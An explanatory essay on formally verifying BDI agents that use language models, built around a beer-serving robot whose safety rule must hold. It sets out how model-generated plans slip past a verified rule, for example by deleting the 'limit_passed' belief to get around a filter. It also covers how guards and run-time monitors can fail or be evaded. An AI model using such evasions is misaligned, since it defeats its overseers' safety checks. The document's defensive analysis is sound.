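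| Request arrives | Robot believes the owner has passed the limit | Plan with a logical test | Plans the cautious checker must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | beer plan | beer plan, refusal plan or neither |
| yes | yes | refusal plan | beer plan, refusal plan or neither |

The bottom row now includes a run in which the robot brings beer despite its belief, so the proof fails. In NatBDI, "neither" would also be unsafe, because a trained network then chooses the next action.

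Even when the proof fails, a good model might never make the mistake that breaks the rule. The failed check is still useful because the violating run shows which pair of sentences the property depends on, and the developer can run the model on that pair. If the robot's beliefs always come from a fixed set of sentences, the developer can compute the model's answer for every pair in advance and give the checker the resulting table. NatBDI's tests involved few enough pairs to make such a table practical. With the table, the check would again cover every run, but only for those sentences and that version of the model. A new sensor that worded its reports differently would invalidate the check.

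The property also becomes ambiguous when beliefs are written in English. In AJPF, an agent believes a statement if it follows from the agent's data by the rules of its programming language. Suppose a robot has the belief "the owner has had eleven beers", and the limit is ten. If only the exact sentence "the owner has passed the limit" counts as believing that the limit has been passed, the robot doesn't believe it, and the property allows another beer. If the language model determines what counts, the same model both selects the plan and determines whether the plan broke the rule. It could fail both times to infer that the owner has passed the limit, and the check would pass.

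### A language model that writes plans

A plan generator like the Bologna prototype leaves the interpreter's rules as they were. The proof remains valid for the plan library that the checker examined, but the first generated plan produces a different program. Suppose the robot receives the goal `cheer_up(owner)`, has no plan for it, and gets this one from the language model:

```
+!cheer_up(owner) <- bring(beer).
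```

The plan uses an action that the robot already had, so it meets the prototype's constraints. But the robot following it brings beer whatever it believes about the limit. The two original plans are still in the library and still correct, but the robot doesn't use them for this goal.

The model's reply may also contain a plan that has the same trigger and context condition as the refusal plan and so replaces it.

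The developer could run the model checker again before adding each new plan. For the beer robot this would take moments, but for a larger program the agent might have to wait hours for permission to continue. A cheaper precaution is a filter that rejects every generated plan containing `bring(beer)`, so that the agent can get beer to its owner only through the original plans. Even then, a generated plan can do the following:

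```
+!cheer_up(owner) <- -limit_passed; !has(owner,beer).
```

The minus sign deletes the belief, so the original beer plan then applies. The robot brings the beer without believing that the owner has passed the limit, so it still satisfies the property. If `limit_passed` comes from a sensor, the next reading should restore the belief in time, but if the robot keeps its own tally, the belief may never return. The filter therefore also has to stop generated plans from changing any belief that the property depends on.

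### A language model that runs the cycle

A beer robot built like the Utah agent has no fixed agent program for a checker to examine. The code around the model is fixed, and one could probably prove, for example, that it never starts a step before the steps it depends on have finished. But the decision to bring beer depends on the model's text, so a checker that allows any text will immediately find a violation.

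A program can still check individual outputs against a formal model, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did in 1,800 test runs. When their agents acted step by step, most of the failed runs ended with an impossible action. These checks give strong evidence about each action, but they don't establish what the agent will try in the next run.

A model checker can also examine a complete plan, as in *VeriPlan* (2025), which describes a planning assistant rather than a BDI agent. A language model writes a plan for the user, and the system translates the plan into the input language of the model checker PRISM and the user's rules into temporal logic. PRISM checks every state of the plan against the rules and reports any broken rules to the user and the language model. The search is exhaustive for that plan, but each new plan needs its own check.

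The translation into formal language remains a source of error. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a language model to turn plans and their expected behaviour into a form that a model checker can process. With GPT-5, the verdicts on whether plans were valid reached an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. A correct model checker makes no mistakes about the formal model it receives, so the shortfall must come mainly from the language model's translation. The score is therefore a measurement of accuracy rather than a proof that the verdicts are correct.

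### Published positions on verification

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by keeping learned components away from high-level decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes such a design for robots in places like nuclear plants. The manuscript dates from October 2022 but only appeared online in June 2026. The architecture contains no language model. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as where to go next, while neural networks and other machine learning handle only narrower functions, such as classifying images. All the system's information passes through the agent and a component that explains its decisions.

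Luckcuck and colleagues argue that their system could be verified because it uses a BDI agent, which AJPF could check if its developers wrote it in Gwendolen. One property they suggest checking is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. But they report no such check. They call their work a "vision paper" and leave the implementation for the future, so it shows only where a proof would fit.

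Luckcuck and colleagues' worked example is a rover that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The agent would try out the instruction internally, find that it can't carry it out, and explain why. This would be a convenient safety test, but each question covers only one instruction in one situation. In a footnote, they add that their approach should also suit systems that learn new plans, as long as both the agent and the explaining component can access the plan store. That access may be enough to explain a new plan, but verification needs more, as the plan for cheering up the owner shows.

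*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes the kind of check that the architecture calls for, carried out on a robot without a language model. Each component has a contract stating what the component guarantees. A Gwendolen agent makes the high-level decisions, and the researchers rewrote the guarantees in its contract as AJPF properties and checked the agent's program against them. A developer could try to write a contract for a language model too, but a useful guarantee such as "the message means what the user said" has no obvious formal definition.

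Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini survey, 81 use machine learning to represent an agent's beliefs, to plan, or both. Only seven use it to revise beliefs and three to filter intentions, and none uses it to generate the options from which an agent chooses. They think machine learning is rare in these three tasks probably because the tasks need outputs that someone can verify, whereas most machine-learning models are black boxes that leave "almost no room for model verification and patching".

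They recommend pairing a learned component with a symbolic one that checks its output. For example, a neural network could quickly flag beliefs that seem to conflict, and a symbolic tool could then verify the revised set. They also prefer plans in a formal language to plans in ordinary text, because other programs can search formal plans for faults. The Bologna prototype is among the few systems they list that produce such plans. Its generated plan for cheering up the owner supports their preference, because a simple program could reject that plan, which is wrong.

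Agiollo and Omicini also write that systems combining learned and symbolic parts are considered more reliable "by design". NatBDI is a reason for caution. Its interpreter is symbolic, but the beer property fails because the interpreter acts on the language model's answers about entailment. A symbolic component makes a property provable only if the property doesn't depend on unverified answers from the model.

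The survey doesn't establish whether anyone has proved anything about the 98 systems. Its six research questions cover topics such as the type of model, how it learns and whether the code is available, but not verification. A separate, brief search found no BDI agent with a language model whose symbolic core had been model checked. Such a system may well exist, because the search covered only the abstracts on the 2026 EMAS programme, four queries to a preprint archive and one general web search.

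AJPF is slow, which might discourage developers from attempting verification, but they have other tools. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes checking programs in vGOAL, another agent language, with the model checkers NuSMV and Storm. If the student project to rebuild NatBDI, *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language*, uses Gwendolen, AJPF could in principle check the agent under different entailment answers, just as it does with different percepts.

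### The case for a small core

The beer property can hold in all four designs if the developer puts a small piece of ordinary code between the decision and the motor:

```
if limit_passed is in the belief base:  block the command
otherwise:                              bring(beer)
```

If every command to bring beer has to pass this run-time check, a proof that there is no other route to the motor extends the guarantee to every run, whether the command came from a programmer's plan, a mistaken entailment or a generated plan. The developer must also make sure that the belief can't change between the test and the action, and that the language model can't delete it. Checking these conditions involves far less code than checking a whole agent.

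Islam, Yao and colleagues presented a related design for a water network at EMAS in 2026. A program trained by reinforcement learning schedules the pumps, and a BDI agent supervises its safety, for example by checking that the water in the tanks stays within permitted levels. When the safety rules change, an engineer can edit the BDI agent instead of retraining the scheduler. In preliminary tests, the combination followed the safety rules better than the scheduler alone, at a similar cost. The system contains no language model, and the test results are not a proof, but a model checker could examine a program like the supervising agent.

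A small core also makes the remaining assumptions easier to find. For the beer robot, the proof narrows the question of whether the language model is reliable to whether a translation error can keep `limit_passed` out of the belief base. The developer can then concentrate tests on sentences about who drank what.

Symbolic components may also be worth having for reasons unrelated to proof. In another EMAS paper, Winikoff reports evidence that language models alone don't control agents well enough, and uses it to argue for symbolic components.

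### Errors outside the core

A sceptic can reply that the proof covers the part least likely to fail. Suppose that, in every thousand requests, a translator gets 50 wrong and the hand-written plans mishandle one. Even if the proof led the programmer to correct every fault in the plans, that would remove only about one error in fifty. Dennis and colleagues give priority to the agent's decisions partly because engineers already trust the underlying control system in many of the situations that interest them. A developer who puts a language model between the user and the agent can't assume that the model deserves the same trust.

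*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection from 38 studies. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary sentences into the planning language PDDL with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2% of the time. The models that Balyo and colleagues tested did far better on a different task, so accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Dantas and colleagues excluded systems in which the language model only processes language for an otherwise classical program. Their figures therefore don't cover designs like ChatBDI, though the translation problem is similar.

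They also found that blocking bad actions may not produce good results. In a study of agents that carried out transactions with software tools, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Likewise, a robot whose guard blocks beer might fetch its owner wine, which the property doesn't cover. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

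Formal methods might also help outside the core. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) call for methods that verify the conversations of agents based on language models. Their paper is a research proposal, published in a conference track for speculative ideas. Such methods could establish, for instance, that an agent always asks for confirmation before it acts on a request, but they would still need a reliable way to recognise which sentences count as confirmation.

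Another option is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) propose a monitor that raises an alarm when an assumption fails, because engineers can't confirm assumptions about a program's surroundings until they know where it will run. However, the library that reads the input may change the input's format before the monitor receives it, so an alarm may not correspond to a real violation. They add a second proof, before the program goes into use, to rule this out.

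For the beer robot, a monitor that reads only the translated messages would have the same problem in a worse form. It would receive the report about Anna's beer with the names swapped and detect no error, and nobody can supply the second proof for a language model. A better monitor would compare the robot's tally with something that doesn't pass through the translator, such as the number of empty bottles, though that number wouldn't show who had emptied them.

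The strength of the objection therefore depends on where the critical belief comes from. If a reliable sensor identifies who takes each bottle, and the robot accepts `limit_passed` only from that sensor, the owner can't persuade the robot to bring another beer, and a proof about the core covers most of what matters. If the robot learns who drank what only from conversation, the same proof can hold while the owner drinks well past the limit.
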